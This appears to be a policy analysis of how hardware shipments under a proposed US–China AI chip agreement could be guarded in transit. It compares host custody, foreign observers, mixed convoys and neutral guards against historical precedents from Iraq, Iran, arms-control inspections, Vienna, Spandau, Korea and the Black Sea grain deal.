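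Their photographs led the Security Council to condemn the incident the same day and to send a delegation to Baghdad that included Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, and Rolf Ekéus, the head of the UN's special commission on Iraqi weapons. On 7 July Iraq admitted that it had been working on three methods of enriching uranium. It then presented calutron equipment to the inspectors and destroyed it under their supervision. In August the Council passed Resolution 707, which barred Iraq from moving or destroying any more weapons-related equipment without telling the inspectors and getting their consent. The MIRI draft has a similar approval rule for chip transfers.

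A chip agreement could not count on such a good result, for two reasons. First, Iraq had just lost a war, was under heavy sanctions and had reason to fear more bombing. If the United States or China drove off with a truckload of chips, it could veto any Security Council resolution, so the photographs would mainly help the rival government justify its own response. Second, Iraq's admission came quickly, nine days after the trucks left Fallujah, but the example truckload would need only about eight days to reach the training limit.

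### Iran's missing uranium

Iran is a current example of a host holding dangerous material that outsiders cannot check. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that the country had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). That is not far short of weapons grade, around 90 per cent. The uranium weighs less than a third of one rack in the truckload example, so it would be easy to move.

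The IAEA's latest estimate of Iran's uranium stockpile still dates from 13 June 2025. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) says that in a report of 1 September 2026, the agency could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) says that in a confidential report from November, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

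A second war began on 28 February 2026, with more strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities, and American planners considered sending troops to deal with the uranium. On 12 June, CBS News' *U.S. military making plans to secure Iran's nuclear materials* (2026) reported that they had discussed having US forces help secure it if the US and Iran reached a deal. The same day, Ynet's *US prepared urgent ground mission to seize Iran's uranium* (2026) reported a separate plan for ground troops to capture it without Iran's consent. Trump had stopped that mission because he feared Iranian retaliation, heavy American casualties and damage to the world economy.

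The memorandum that the two governments signed on 17 June included neither plan. They agreed to decide later what to do with the uranium, with dilution inside Iran under IAEA supervision as the minimum, according to China Daily's *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026). DeCamp (2026), in *MoU Released by the US Says Enriched Uranium Will Be Downblended*, noted that Washington had backed off its demand to take the uranium out of the country. On paper, at least, two governments that had just been at war preferred host custody with outside supervision to foreign guards or removal.

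The compromise did not hold. i24NEWS's *US says no Iran deal without enriched uranium handover* (2026) reported that by 11 July Washington was again refusing any deal without a handover of the uranium, which it believed was buried under the bombed sites. The memorandum had allowed 60 days, which the parties could extend, to reach a final agreement, but there was still none in November. On 11 November Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran "will not remove a single atom of enriched nuclear material" and that it had told this to Russia, which had often been mentioned as a possible destination for the stock.

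Iran also has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, asked the Security Council in October for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained to the IAEA's board that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the uranium for a year and a half. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

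Inspectors use "continuity of knowledge" to mean an unbroken record of where material is and who has had access to it. The record is hard to restore after a break. In *Verifying Uranium Stocks Will Be A 'Heavy Slog' After Monitoring Gap*, Furlong reports former officials' view that success would depend on how much access inspectors got.

Iran is an imperfect guide to chip convoys, because foreign bombing interrupted the inspections there and the missing uranium may be under the rubble. But the uncertainty is itself damaging, because a government with sole custody can't easily prove that it has kept its word, and its rivals start to plan for the worst. If Chinese police took a truckload of chips out of sight for a week, the US government might never learn whether any had gone missing. China would have the same problem if American police did this.

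### Adding foreign observers

The usual reply is to let host forces guard the shipment while foreign observers travel with them. The United States and the Soviet Union used a version of this for their missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the START treaty of 1991 cut their long-range nuclear forces. Under both treaties, each side's inspectors visited the other's bases. Host officials, called the "in-country escort", accompanied the inspectors from arrival to departure, while the host's own troops kept custody of the missiles.

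Under the INF treaty, the host arranged transport and meals for the inspectors, who had legal immunity. Once inspectors named a site to inspect, the host had an hour to stop relevant missiles and equipment from leaving it. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. The Americans were at Votkinsk, in the Urals region, and the Soviets were at Magna, Utah.

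At Votkinsk, the Americans had installed an X-ray machine to check that railcars leaving the plant did not contain banned missiles. In March 1990, during an argument about how to operate it, Soviet officials sent missiles out without letting the Americans scan them. The inspectors protested and told Washington, but they had no power to hold the train. The two governments then settled the argument and scanning resumed.

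Soviet inspectors were outside an American plant at the time, which probably helped, because each government could expect its inspectors to be treated the way it treated the other's. Iraq had no inspectors abroad who could be mistreated in return. A chip agreement between the United States and China would have the same balance as the missile treaties if both were moving chips at the same time. If one finished first, it could no longer respond in kind to mistreatment of its inspectors.

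The treaties are a weaker precedent for the journey. Inspectors mostly counted missiles at bases, factories and destruction sites, and did not travel with them between sites. The INF treaty gave each side up to 25 days to complete a move. If a government had the example truckload to itself for 25 days, it could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, so observers would have to stay with the chips or check them much sooner.

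Observers also need the host to keep admitting them. New START, the 2010 successor to START, allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Both sides paused them in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia withdrew its sites from inspection. American inspectors had not returned when the treaty expired in February 2026.

On a chip convoy, observers could check the load's serial numbers and seals before departure and again on arrival, and keep the truck in view on the way. With their own satellite phone and location tracker, they could report an unplanned stop within minutes. But they could not make the driver turn back, force open a depot gate or overrule a customs officer, and they would have to leave their vehicle if the host's commander told them to.

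Still, the observers' presence would take away the host's best option, which is to steal the chips secretly. The host would have to swap racks in front of the observers or remove the observers first, and removing them would warn the rival government. Diversion would be closer to open seizure, and the rival could start to respond on the first day.

The agreement would need a rule for what happens when guards and observers become separated. The rule could copy the INF treaty's freeze on movement and require the truck to stop until the observers are back beside it. If the truck drives on without them, the parties could treat the whole load as unverified until inspectors have checked every chip. That check would need a complete list of serial numbers, which the MIRI draft does not guarantee.

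## Can rival states share one convoy?

A convoy with host guards and foreign observers already includes people from two rival governments, which could go further and share the guarding. In the fullest version, the United States and China would both supply armed guards for every truck in both countries. In a lighter version, only one side, normally the host, would carry weapons while the other side's people rode along and watched. The two could also take turns, with American guards on one leg of the journey and Chinese guards on the next.

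A shared convoy gives each government a witness it already trusts. A Chinese official who doubts the American paperwork can call a Chinese officer in the car behind the truck, and that officer would find it hard to steal anything while the host's guards were watching. Taking turns as escort loses most of this benefit, because whoever is on duty is alone with the chips.

Rival states have seldom shared a convoy. Their navies helped guard the ships that carried Syria's chemical weapons away in 2014, but most of the evidence on whether rivals can share one comes from patrols, a prison, a border post, aircraft and grain ships.

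### The four-power patrols in Vienna

After the Second World War, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union occupied Vienna. Each ran its own part of the city, but they controlled the inner district jointly and rotated the chairmanship monthly. Garland (2015) explains that the main Austrian government offices were there, so any power that held the district alone could have pressured the government.

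The occupiers also ran a joint International Patrol, which began on 5 August 1945 with three military policemen in a jeep. When the French joined in September, the crews needed larger cars. Each man wore his own army's uniform with a shared badge. The patrols watched for traffic offences by Allied vehicles and handled incidents between soldiers of different powers. Any Allied soldier they stopped would find a policeman from his own army in the car.

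The patrol lasted until the four armies left Austria in September 1955, Garland notes. Relations were rougher outside the shared cars. *A cold war army of occupation* (Brown, 1995) describes American and Soviet soldiers in Vienna as sometimes in deadly conflict. In April 1948 the Soviet authorities threatened to end all cooperation with the Americans in Austria after US military police freed a woman from a Soviet car, according to the Gisborne Herald's *Russians Threaten Breach with U.S. Forces in Austria* (1948). In June, six Soviet soldiers forced a British patrol at gunpoint to release two drunken comrades, the Gisborne Herald (1948) reported. Three years later, two Soviet soldiers shot dead an American military policeman who had challenged them in the international district, according to the American Battle Monuments Commission's *Paul J. Gresens*.

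The Vienna patrol shows that armed rivals can share a car every day for ten years, even while their countries are close to war. But the patrol mostly dealt with bad driving and quarrels, and it carried no cargo that one of the four governments badly wanted.

### Taking turns at Spandau

Spandau prison in West Berlin is a better test of custody. The same four powers held seven Nazi leaders there from 1947, and after 1966 Rudolf Hess was the only prisoner left.

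Spandau prison had two layers of guards. Rubin (2009) quotes its last British governor, Tony Le Tissier, who wrote that warders from all four nations worked together inside around the clock, while soldiers from one nation at a time guarded the walls in month-long turns. The outer guard was an officer and 37 soldiers in the 1980s, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In Spandau prison, Rudolph Hess leads a Spartan life*.

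Alternating the guards monthly would be dangerous on its own, because the example truckload could reach the draft's training limit in just over a quarter of that time. Alternation was acceptable at Spandau because the foreign warders stayed inside no matter which army guarded the walls. A convoy could copy this by changing its armed guards from leg to leg while one observer from each side stays with the load throughout. Every change would also need a fresh check of seals and serial numbers.

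All decisions at Spandau prison had to be unanimous, according to Gateway to Russia's *U.S. and USSR jointly ran this UNIQUE prison*. Goda's *Tales from Spandau* adds that the prison had no governing body after 1948 and could change only through painful international negotiations. Moscow repeatedly refused to release Hess, who stayed until he hanged himself in 1987, aged 93. Yet the arrangement survived the Berlin blockade and every later crisis. According to Goda, it lasted because the Western powers feared losing their rights in West Berlin if they left, and the Soviets would not give up their part in punishing the prisoners.

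Requiring unanimity suited a prison run by four powers, because the prisoner stayed in his cell when they disagreed. The same rule is riskier for a shared convoy, where a disagreement between a truck's two crews may leave $45 million of chips stuck at the side of a road.

### The killings at Panmunjom

The Joint Security Area at Panmunjom, on the line between the two Koreas, is a more worrying case. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Joint Security Area*, it was originally neutral ground where both sides' guards could move freely, with a limit of 35 military police on duty. The guards had no common commander, since North Korea's answered to its army and the other side's answered to the American-led United Nations Command.

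On 18 August 1976 the UN Command sent a party to prune a poplar that blocked the view between two of its posts. A North Korean officer told them to stop. The American in charge, Captain Arthur Bonifas, told them to carry on, and the North Korean officer called for more guards. In the fight that followed, the North Koreans killed Bonifas and another American officer, Lieutenant Mark Barrett. Three days later American and South Korean soldiers cut the whole tree down, with bombers flying in support.

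The Press' *Border treaty* (1976) reported that the two sides had signed a new security agreement by early September. They now enforced the demarcation line inside the area, and North Korea lost its checkpoints on the southern half. In 2018 the Koreas and the UN Command agreed to try mixing guards again, with soldiers from each Korea posted on the other's side, according to NK News' *Two Koreas, UNC agree on guard duty rules*. The plan achieved little, and in late 2023 North Korea's guards began carrying pistols again.

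A convoy can get some of that separation by putting the two crews in different vehicles, one in front of the truck and one behind. The fight started because each side thought it had the right to decide about routine gardening. On a chip convoy, a fuel stop or a detour might cause a similar dispute, so the parties would do well to agree on the route and the permitted stops before the truck leaves.

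### Both sides aboard an aircraft

The Open Skies Treaty, in force from 2002, is a rough precedent for a shared convoy. Its members, which included the United States and Russia, flew unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory. The visitors submitted a flight plan, and the host could propose changes. Host officers then flew with the visitors to check that they kept to the plan and used only permitted sensors. The host could also insist on supplying the plane, and the visitors' officers then came aboard to watch the crew.

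One pilot was in command, and the treaty listed the acceptable reasons for leaving the route, such as bad weather or a medical emergency. Both governments could have copies of the same pictures. Shared pictures would be useful for a convoy too, because two witnesses who each report only to their own government may give different accounts.

Members of the Open Skies Treaty completed more than 1,500 flights, but cooperation aboard the aircraft did not protect the treaty from disputes between their governments. Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad, the United States restricted flights over Hawaii, and in 2019 Russia refused to let a flight cover a large military exercise. The United States withdrew in November 2020 and Russia about a year later.

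### The Black Sea Grain Initiative

The most useful recent case is the grain deal that Russia and Ukraine made while at war with each other. Russia's invasion in February 2022 had stopped merchant shipping from Ukraine's Black Sea ports. That July, the two countries and Türkiye agreed to let food and fertiliser out through three of those ports. The United Nations' *Initiative on the Safe Transportation of Grain and Foodstuffs from Ukrainian Ports* set a term of 120 days, which renewed automatically unless a party gave notice to end or change the deal.

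No warships escorted the grain. The parties promised not to attack the ships, and the Joint Coordination Centre's *Procedures for Merchant Vessels* barred military vessels, aircraft and drones from coming within 10 nautical miles of any ship in the corridor outside Ukrainian waters. The centre, in Istanbul, had staff from the three countries and the UN. It told each party where the ships would be, and the parties' representatives told their own armed forces.

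Inspectors from Russia, Ukraine, Türkiye and the UN boarded every ship near Istanbul, both on its way to Ukraine and on its way back. Inbound ships had to be empty, and outbound ships could carry only food and fertiliser. The teams also checked for unauthorised people on board. In *The UN staff helping Ukraine feed the world*, Ismini Palla told Richards that the inspectors divided up the work and then decided together whether to clear the ship. UN inspectors helped calm disagreements. If everything was in order, an inspection could take as little as an hour.

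This worked well at first. By mid-July 2023 ships had made 1,003 voyages from the three ports and carried 32.8 million tonnes of food to 45 countries, according to the United Nations' *Operational update from the Office of the UN Coordinator* (2023). But the pace of inspections had been falling since the previous October:

| Month | Completed inspections per day | Exports (million tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
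| October 2022 | 10.6 | 4.2 |
| January 2023 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| March 2023 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| May 2023 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| June 2023 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| July 2023 (to the 14th) | 0.8 | 0.3 |

In January some American and Ukrainian officials accused Russia of slowing the inspections on purpose. Keaten reports in *Inspections of Ukrainian grain ships halved since October* that a Russian official denied it. By the summer Russia was open about at least part of the slowdown. The United Nations (2023) announced on 1 June that Russia had told the centre it would limit registrations for one of the ports, Yuzhny, until exports of ammonia piped from Russia began.

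The centre had also cut its inspection teams from three to two in late May. The United Nations (2023) reported that the teams inspected nothing from 1 to 4 June because the parties could not agree on which ships to inspect, and that on eight days in the first half of the month at least one party would not register new ships. The average inspection lengthened from 2 hours 12 minutes in February to 4 hours 12 minutes in July.

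On 17 July Russia ended the deal and withdrew its security guarantees for shipping in the north-western Black Sea, according to *The Secretary-General press remarks on the Black Sea Initiative* (United Nations, 2023). By then, the parties had approved no new ships since 27 June, and only one vessel was still loading.

Russia had suspended its participation once before, in October 2022, after a drone attack on its fleet at Sevastopol. Some ships kept sailing with the approval of Türkiye and the UN, and Russia returned within days. The other parties could manage without Russia's inspectors for a while, but the ships still depended on Russia's promise not to attack them.

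### How a rival could hold up the trucks

The grain deal let each side check that the ships carried no weapons, but it left the ships open to obstruction. A chip agreement that required a mixed crew on every truck would have the same weakness. Suppose a country has 1,200 truckloads to move within the 120 days that Article V of the MIRI draft allows. If mixed crews can handle 10.6 trucks a day, the grain inspectors' best rate, the job takes 113 days. At two trucks a day, their rate in June 2023, it takes 600 days.

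Which government would want to cause a delay depends on the cargo. The United States would want China's existing chips to reach monitored sites quickly, and China would want the same for American chips, so neither has much reason to delay the other's relocations. A host that regrets signing the treaty might delay them instead, for instance by issuing the foreign guards' visas slowly. A rival has more reason to delay new chips, because it benefits from every week they sit at the factory. Either government might also stop the trucks to win a concession on something else, as Russia tried to do over ammonia.

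If a crew fails to turn up, the truck could be allowed to leave without it after a set wait, perhaps a day, with sealed racks, a neutral observer and a video link to both capitals. Any delay caused by the host would have to be excluded from that wait. Otherwise the host could keep foreign witnesses off the truck by holding up their visas.

### Armed foreigners on the motorway

A shared convoy would require each government to let the other's armed guards into its territory, and there are good reasons to doubt that either would.

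American law makes a shared convoy harder to arrange but probably doesn't rule it out. Federal law bars most foreigners on temporary visas from having guns, with exceptions for police from a "friendly foreign government" on official business and for foreign officials whom the State Department designates. A president could perhaps use the second exception for Chinese guards, but the politics would be awful. In April 2023 federal prosecutors charged two men with running an undeclared Chinese police outpost in Manhattan, and Chinese officers carrying rifles on an interstate would be much harder to defend in Congress than that outpost.

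Even unarmed inspectors have worried American legislators. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it attached 28 conditions. One kept inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad. Another required the government to get a search warrant if a site's owner refused to let inspectors in. The following year, Congress allowed the president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security.

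China has its own historical reasons for objecting to American soldiers on its transport routes. After the Boxer Uprising, a 1901 protocol let foreign powers keep troops along the route from Beijing to the sea, and an American infantry regiment helped guard the railway there until 1938. Japan also had a garrison in the area under the protocol, and that garrison's clash with Chinese troops near Beijing in 1937 was the start of full-scale war between the two countries.

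China was also wary of inspectors when it helped negotiate the nuclear test-ban treaty in the 1990s. It wanted on-site inspections to be a rare last resort and objected to letting other countries' intelligence trigger them. It also wanted to require a two-thirds vote of the treaty's executive council to approve any inspection. The negotiators compromised on 30 votes out of 51, slightly fewer than China had asked for.

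These objections make armed mixed crews look unrealistic, but they are weaker against unarmed observers, whom both countries have accepted. Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors have visited each country many times, despite the Senate's conditions, and Soviet inspectors lived in Utah under the INF treaty. Chinese officers have also worked aboard US Coast Guard cutters in the North Pacific under a 1993 agreement against illegal driftnet fishing. In June 2018 a joint team boarded the fishing vessel *Run Da*, which the Americans then arranged to hand over to China. The boarding took place on the high seas, so neither country had to admit the other's police to its territory.

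Chip inspections would still need substantial access. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately, with no new technology, but warn that the access might be politically difficult. Letting inspectors ride in a car behind a truck is a smaller concession than letting them walk around inside a data centre, so a government that has already agreed to the inspections would find it hard to refuse.

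### Opposite orders at the roadside

Suppose the two governments choose armed mixed crews anyway. A truck carrying eight racks is driving through Ohio at two in the morning, with six US marshals in front and six Chinese armed police behind. The marshals get a call telling them that the owner of the racks has persuaded a federal judge to block the transfer, and that they must take the truck to a police compound until the hearing.

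The Chinese commander calls Beijing. Officials there have never heard of the lawsuit and suspect this is the first step in diverting the chips. They order the commander to keep the truck on the agreed route. The marshals tell the driver to take the next exit, and the Chinese car pulls across the road to block it.

Two national crews in one convoy could end up shooting at each other even if both are obeying their governments and nobody is trying to steal the chips. Under the United Nations principles on police use of firearms, neither crew may shoot to keep or take the cargo, but each may shoot in self-defence. If a marshal walks towards the Chinese car with a hand on a holster and a nervous officer draws first, people on both sides could honestly believe they are about to die.

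In January 1946, three Soviet officers at St. Pölten boarded the Mozart Express, an American military train that ran from Munich to Vienna through the Soviet zone of Austria. An American sergeant named Dixon tried to get them off, then shot one dead and badly wounded another. Dixon stood trial for murder, and Nuremberg.media's *US Tech Sergeant Stands Trial for Murder of Soviet Officer* (2021) describes testimony that differed by nationality. The Soviet officer who escaped unharmed said that Dixon had been rude, pushed them out of the train and opened fire. American passengers said that the officers had boarded illegally and that Dixon had spoken to them first, in English.

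If the Chinese observers were unarmed, the Ohio stop would be unpleasant but much safer. They would protest, film the detour, follow the truck to the compound and stay beside it. If the guards alternated and only the marshals were on duty, there would be no confrontation, but Beijing would have no witness when the truck went through the gate.

If both crews are armed, the governments would need to settle at least these points beforehand:

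- The host's officer commands the convoy's movements, and command passes to the next host's officer at each border. Canada and the United States use a similar rule for joint police crews on their shared waters, though they are close allies.
- Either crew can demand a halt, but neither can change the destination alone. An engine lock that needs a code from each crew would help to enforce this.
- A halt has a time limit, perhaps six hours. After that, the truck goes to the nearest holding site on a list that both governments have approved, and both crews go with it.
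- A commander who receives an order that conflicts with the route plan tells the other commander before acting on it. Both then call a joint duty desk with a line to each capital.
- Guards may fire only to protect life, never to hold or move the truck. Rifles stay locked in the vehicles, and nobody draws a weapon to win an argument with the other crew or with local officials.
- Cameras in every vehicle send the same recording to both governments.

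In Ohio, the marshals would have had to tell the Chinese commander about the court order before taking the exit, and the truck would have waited while the duty desk explained the order to Beijing. The treaty would also need an exception to the time limit, or at least a holding site that American judges accept, because requiring marshals to ignore a court would cause another legal fight.

All this assumes both governments want the shipment to arrive. If the host decided to seize the chips, six Chinese guards with rifles could delay the seizure by a few minutes, at the risk of starting a gunfight between two nuclear powers. Unarmed observers with a satellite phone could report the seizure as quickly as the guards could.

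## Would guards from a neutral state be accepted?

The danger in the Ohio example came from two armed crews taking orders from rival governments. Guards from a third country would remove that danger, provided Washington and Beijing could agree on which country. A state counts as neutral here if both governments accept it.

In the law of war, by contrast, neutrality is a status that countries have while others are fighting. The 1907 Hague Convention on neutral powers forbids warring states to move troops or supply convoys across neutral territory, and forbids neutral states to allow it. The United States and China are not at war, so no country is legally neutral between them, though Switzerland and Austria have promised to stay out of any war. If the United States and China went to war, a neutral transit state might have to stop a convoy that its own soldiers had been guarding.

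Formal tests of neutrality can be very loose. The armistice that stopped the Korean War in July 1953 counted a country as neutral if its "combatant forces have not participated in the hostilities in Korea". Poland and Czechoslovakia passed, although both were Soviet allies. India passed too, although it had sent a medical unit, the 60th Parachute Field Ambulance, which Pillay's *Against All Odds* counts among the country's contributions in Korea. Even members of a military alliance can be acceptable, as Denmark and Norway were when their ships collected Syria's chemical weapons.

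### Little to gain and little to die for

A neutral government has less reason to steal chips than either rival, because it is not racing either of them and may not have a data centre that could run the racks. It also has no obvious interest in delaying the shipments, whereas Russia had an interest in delaying the grain ships.

But neutrality also gives a state less reason to accept casualties. A small country's defence minister would struggle to explain to a soldier's parents why their child died protecting an American cloud company's hardware. A gang, or a government using one, might expect the guards to leave if it threatened them seriously enough.

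This weakness matters less than it would for troops defending a city, since escorts normally aren't allowed to shoot just to save the cargo. Their job is mainly to stay with the truck and report honestly on what happened. But if they abandon the truck for even an hour, someone could get to the chips unobserved.

### The Indian guards in Korea

The most complete test of neutral custody began a few weeks after the Korean armistice. More than 22,000 captured Chinese and North Korean soldiers did not want to go home. China and North Korea demanded them back, but the UN Command refused to return anyone by force. Another 359 prisoners, nearly all South Koreans, refused to leave the northern side.

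In June 1953, the two sides in the Korean War agreed to hand all prisoners who refused to go home to a Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission, made up of India, Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia. India chaired it and supplied all the guards. United Nations Command's *The Korean Question* (1954) sets out the timetable. Each side had 90 days to send people into the camps to persuade its former soldiers to return. A political conference then had 30 days to decide what to do with the rest, and anyone still held after 120 days would become a civilian.

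The guards, known as the Custodian Force India, numbered about 6,000. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, would not let them onto South Korean soil, so the UN Command flew them by helicopter from its ships off Inchon into the demilitarised zone. *Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission*, a page by medal collectors, reports that objections from Rhee's government later kept India out of the 1954 Geneva conference on Korea.

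A transit state could bar chip guards in the same way. The parties could fly a few loads around it, but flying hundreds of truckloads would be much harder.

The force was too small at first. An Indian paratrooper interviewed in *India New Delhi (2)* recalls that five battalions went by sea, could not manage the camps, and had to be reinforced by his battalion, which came by air. Meanwhile, the Indian commander asked the UN Command to deliver 1,000 prisoners a day instead of 3,000.

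During the handover, prisoners threw stones when they saw Chinese and North Korean observers beside the processing tables. The unarmed Indian guards did not have to use force, according to the Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission's *The Korean Question* (1954). The UN Command wanted the observers gone, but the five neutral states agreed unanimously that the armistice terms allowed them, and asked both sides to stay away voluntarily. The UN Command agreed but the other side refused, so the Indians limited the number of observers and kept them out of stone-throwing range. The Indian force had custody of all the prisoners by 24 September.

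The Indians used force sparingly afterwards. In early October, guards shot and killed a few prisoners during disturbances in the camps. On 15 October, about 500 Chinese prisoners left their compound to hear the first explanations only after the guards made a "show of force". But when the Chinese and North Koreans demanded that the guards drag unwilling prisoners to the sessions, India refused, with Swedish and Swiss support. Only 137 of the 3,224 Chinese and North Korean prisoners interviewed chose to go home.

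The guards had much less control inside the fences. The prisoners arrived in organised groups whose leaders used violence against anyone who wanted to go home, and the commission reported that those who did had to come forward secretly, in fear of their lives. The Indians held 17 prisoners accused of murdering fellow prisoners in the camps. They dropped the case against seven after the northern side refused to send witnesses, and the court trying the other ten broke up before the force left. The commission's records include an Indian report that an American field hospital had served as a base for covert operations. The UN Command denied that it had tried to control the prisoners.

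A sealed rack of chips is in some ways easier to guard than people, who can riot or kill each other. But guards who control only the outside of a shipment may likewise miss what is happening inside it, so they would need the right to check seals and serial numbers themselves.

### How the custody ended

By January 1954 the political conference had still not met. The UN Command read the armistice as requiring the prisoners' release on 23 January, while China and North Korea wanted the neutrals to keep them and restart the explanations. The commission's Indian chairman, Lieutenant General K. S. Thimayya, decided instead to return the prisoners to the armies that had handed them over, starting on 20 January. He warned both sides not to change the prisoners' status unilaterally.

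The UN Command took its prisoners back and declared them free men three days later. Around 14,000 Chinese sailed for Taiwan, and about 7,600 Koreans went to South Korea. The Chinese and North Koreans refused to take back the 21 Americans, one Briton and roughly 325 Koreans still in the north. The Indian guards left at midnight on 22 January anyway, and these former prisoners stayed in an unguarded camp for several days before the northern side accepted them.

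Another 88 men, who wanted to live in neutral countries, sailed to India with the guards. The commission closed on 21 February, and the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament the next day that the last Indian contingent would leave on the 23rd (Hansard, 1954).

Neutral custody had worked in that neither side seized the prisoners and nearly all of them went where they had said they wanted to go, but it did not settle who was right. Neutral guards holding a disputed truckload of chips could face the same choice Thimayya did, and returning it to the previous custodian might be what the other side fears. The agreement would have to name a destination in advance for chips whose ownership or approval is still in dispute on the last day. It should also forbid the guards to leave before someone has signed for the load.

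### The inspectors at the ports

The armistice created a second neutral body, the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, which was to check that neither army was building up its strength. The UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland as members, and the other side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. Troops could rotate, and worn-out aircraft, vehicles and weapons could be replaced one for one, but only through five named ports of entry on each side. The commission kept an inspection team at each port and could send mobile teams elsewhere to investigate suspected violations.

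The teams were unarmed, and they depended on their hosts for transport, housing and information. In the north, Swedish and Swiss inspectors complained that they saw only what their hosts chose to show them. The UN Command accused North Korea of bringing in combat aircraft by other routes. Such charges were hard to investigate because the Polish and Czechoslovak members usually voted against the Swedes and Swiss, and there was no fifth member to break the tie.

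South Korea had a different objection to the teams, whose Polish and Czechoslovak members it regarded as spies. In August 1955, crowds attacked the teams' compounds, which American soldiers defended. The UN Command suspended the inspections in the south at the end of May 1956. The teams there withdrew to the demilitarised zone in June, and those in the north followed. A year later, the UN Command announced that it would no longer observe the limits on new weapons. Swedish and Swiss officers are still at Panmunjom, but they have not inspected the ports since 1956.

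Being armed only partly explains why the Indian force finished its task and the inspection teams did not. India also held the prisoners itself, in two camps, for a fixed period, and both armies wanted the matter closed. The inspectors had to watch the whole peninsula indefinitely without controlling anything that passed through it.

Votes in the repatriation commission also split along predictable lines, but India could decide the result and did not always take the same side. A Czechoslovak proposal to break up the prisoners' organisations failed because India declined to support it. Three months later, India joined Poland and Czechoslovakia in approving an interim report, while Sweden and Switzerland abstained.

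Chip shipments should be guarded by one country that both rivals trust, or at least distrust equally. Letting Washington and Beijing each pick a neutral country would be easier to negotiate, but the rivals' disagreements would probably carry over to the guards. Neutral guards would also be more useful travelling with the chips than waiting at a port, since a government that wants to avoid a port can use another route.

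### What would make a state acceptable now?

The neutral country would need enough guards. If the parties must move 1,200 truckloads in 120 days, as in the earlier example, ten trucks leave each day. If a round trip takes five days, 50 crews are away at once. With 12 guards per crew, that requires 600 people, or perhaps 1,000 with reserves. Covering both the United States and China might take 2,000. India sent three times as many to Korea, but many small states could not send even 2,000.

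Military ties are the most obvious obstacle. China is unlikely to welcome troops from an American treaty ally, and the United States would be just as wary of troops from a country that depends on Chinese weapons. Most of the neutral nations of the 1953 Korean armistice would fail this test today, since Poland and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999 and Sweden joined in 2024.

Dependence on chips is harder to avoid, because most countries that want advanced AI hardware have to buy it from American or Chinese designers. A neutral state with no AI plans can tolerate this dependence, but one that wants a large AI industry has more to lose if a supplier cuts it off and more use for the racks it is guarding. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* notes that the United Arab Emirates, India and Singapore objected when an earlier American rule would have kept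 them at least a generation behind the best chips. Their objection was reasonable, but it makes them less convincing as disinterested guards.

Smuggling is another concern. On 19 November 2026, the US government began to require licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, or transferring them within those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, says that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if the required reports are filed.

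The evidence behind the list is uneven. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes reports that some chips from $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed may have gone to China. Megaspeed is based in Singapore, though Johnson calls it Chinese. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the rule for never explaining why Brazil is on the list, and suggests that the most likely reason is a data centre planned by TikTok and under construction at the port of Pecém.

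An administration that has just called Singapore or Brazil a diversion risk would have trouble persuading Congress to trust that country's army with thousands of racks. Being on the list does not show that a country's soldiers would steal anything, though, and the exemption for American companies suggests that Washington is mainly worried about who buys the chips.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure the supply chains behind AI, may make some countries harder for Beijing to accept, just as the licensing rule does for Washington. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts seven signatories of its declaration at the launch in December 2025, including Singapore, and 25 by August 2026. The National (2026) listed India, Sweden and Finland among the members in June.

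The declaration, reprinted in full in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, does not mention China or promise military help. Much of it is about investment and fair markets. But its signatories stress that they should coordinate how they protect sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern", and they want data centres free from such countries' control. Chinese officials could easily take this to mean China.

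The partnership has since moved closer to dealing with shipments. In June 2026 the US State Department announced a "Pax Pass" platform to help high-value AI goods move between partners (IANS, *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains*, 2026). In November ten governments signed a San Francisco Declaration on safeguarding sensitive AI technology: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the Emirates and Britain (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026).

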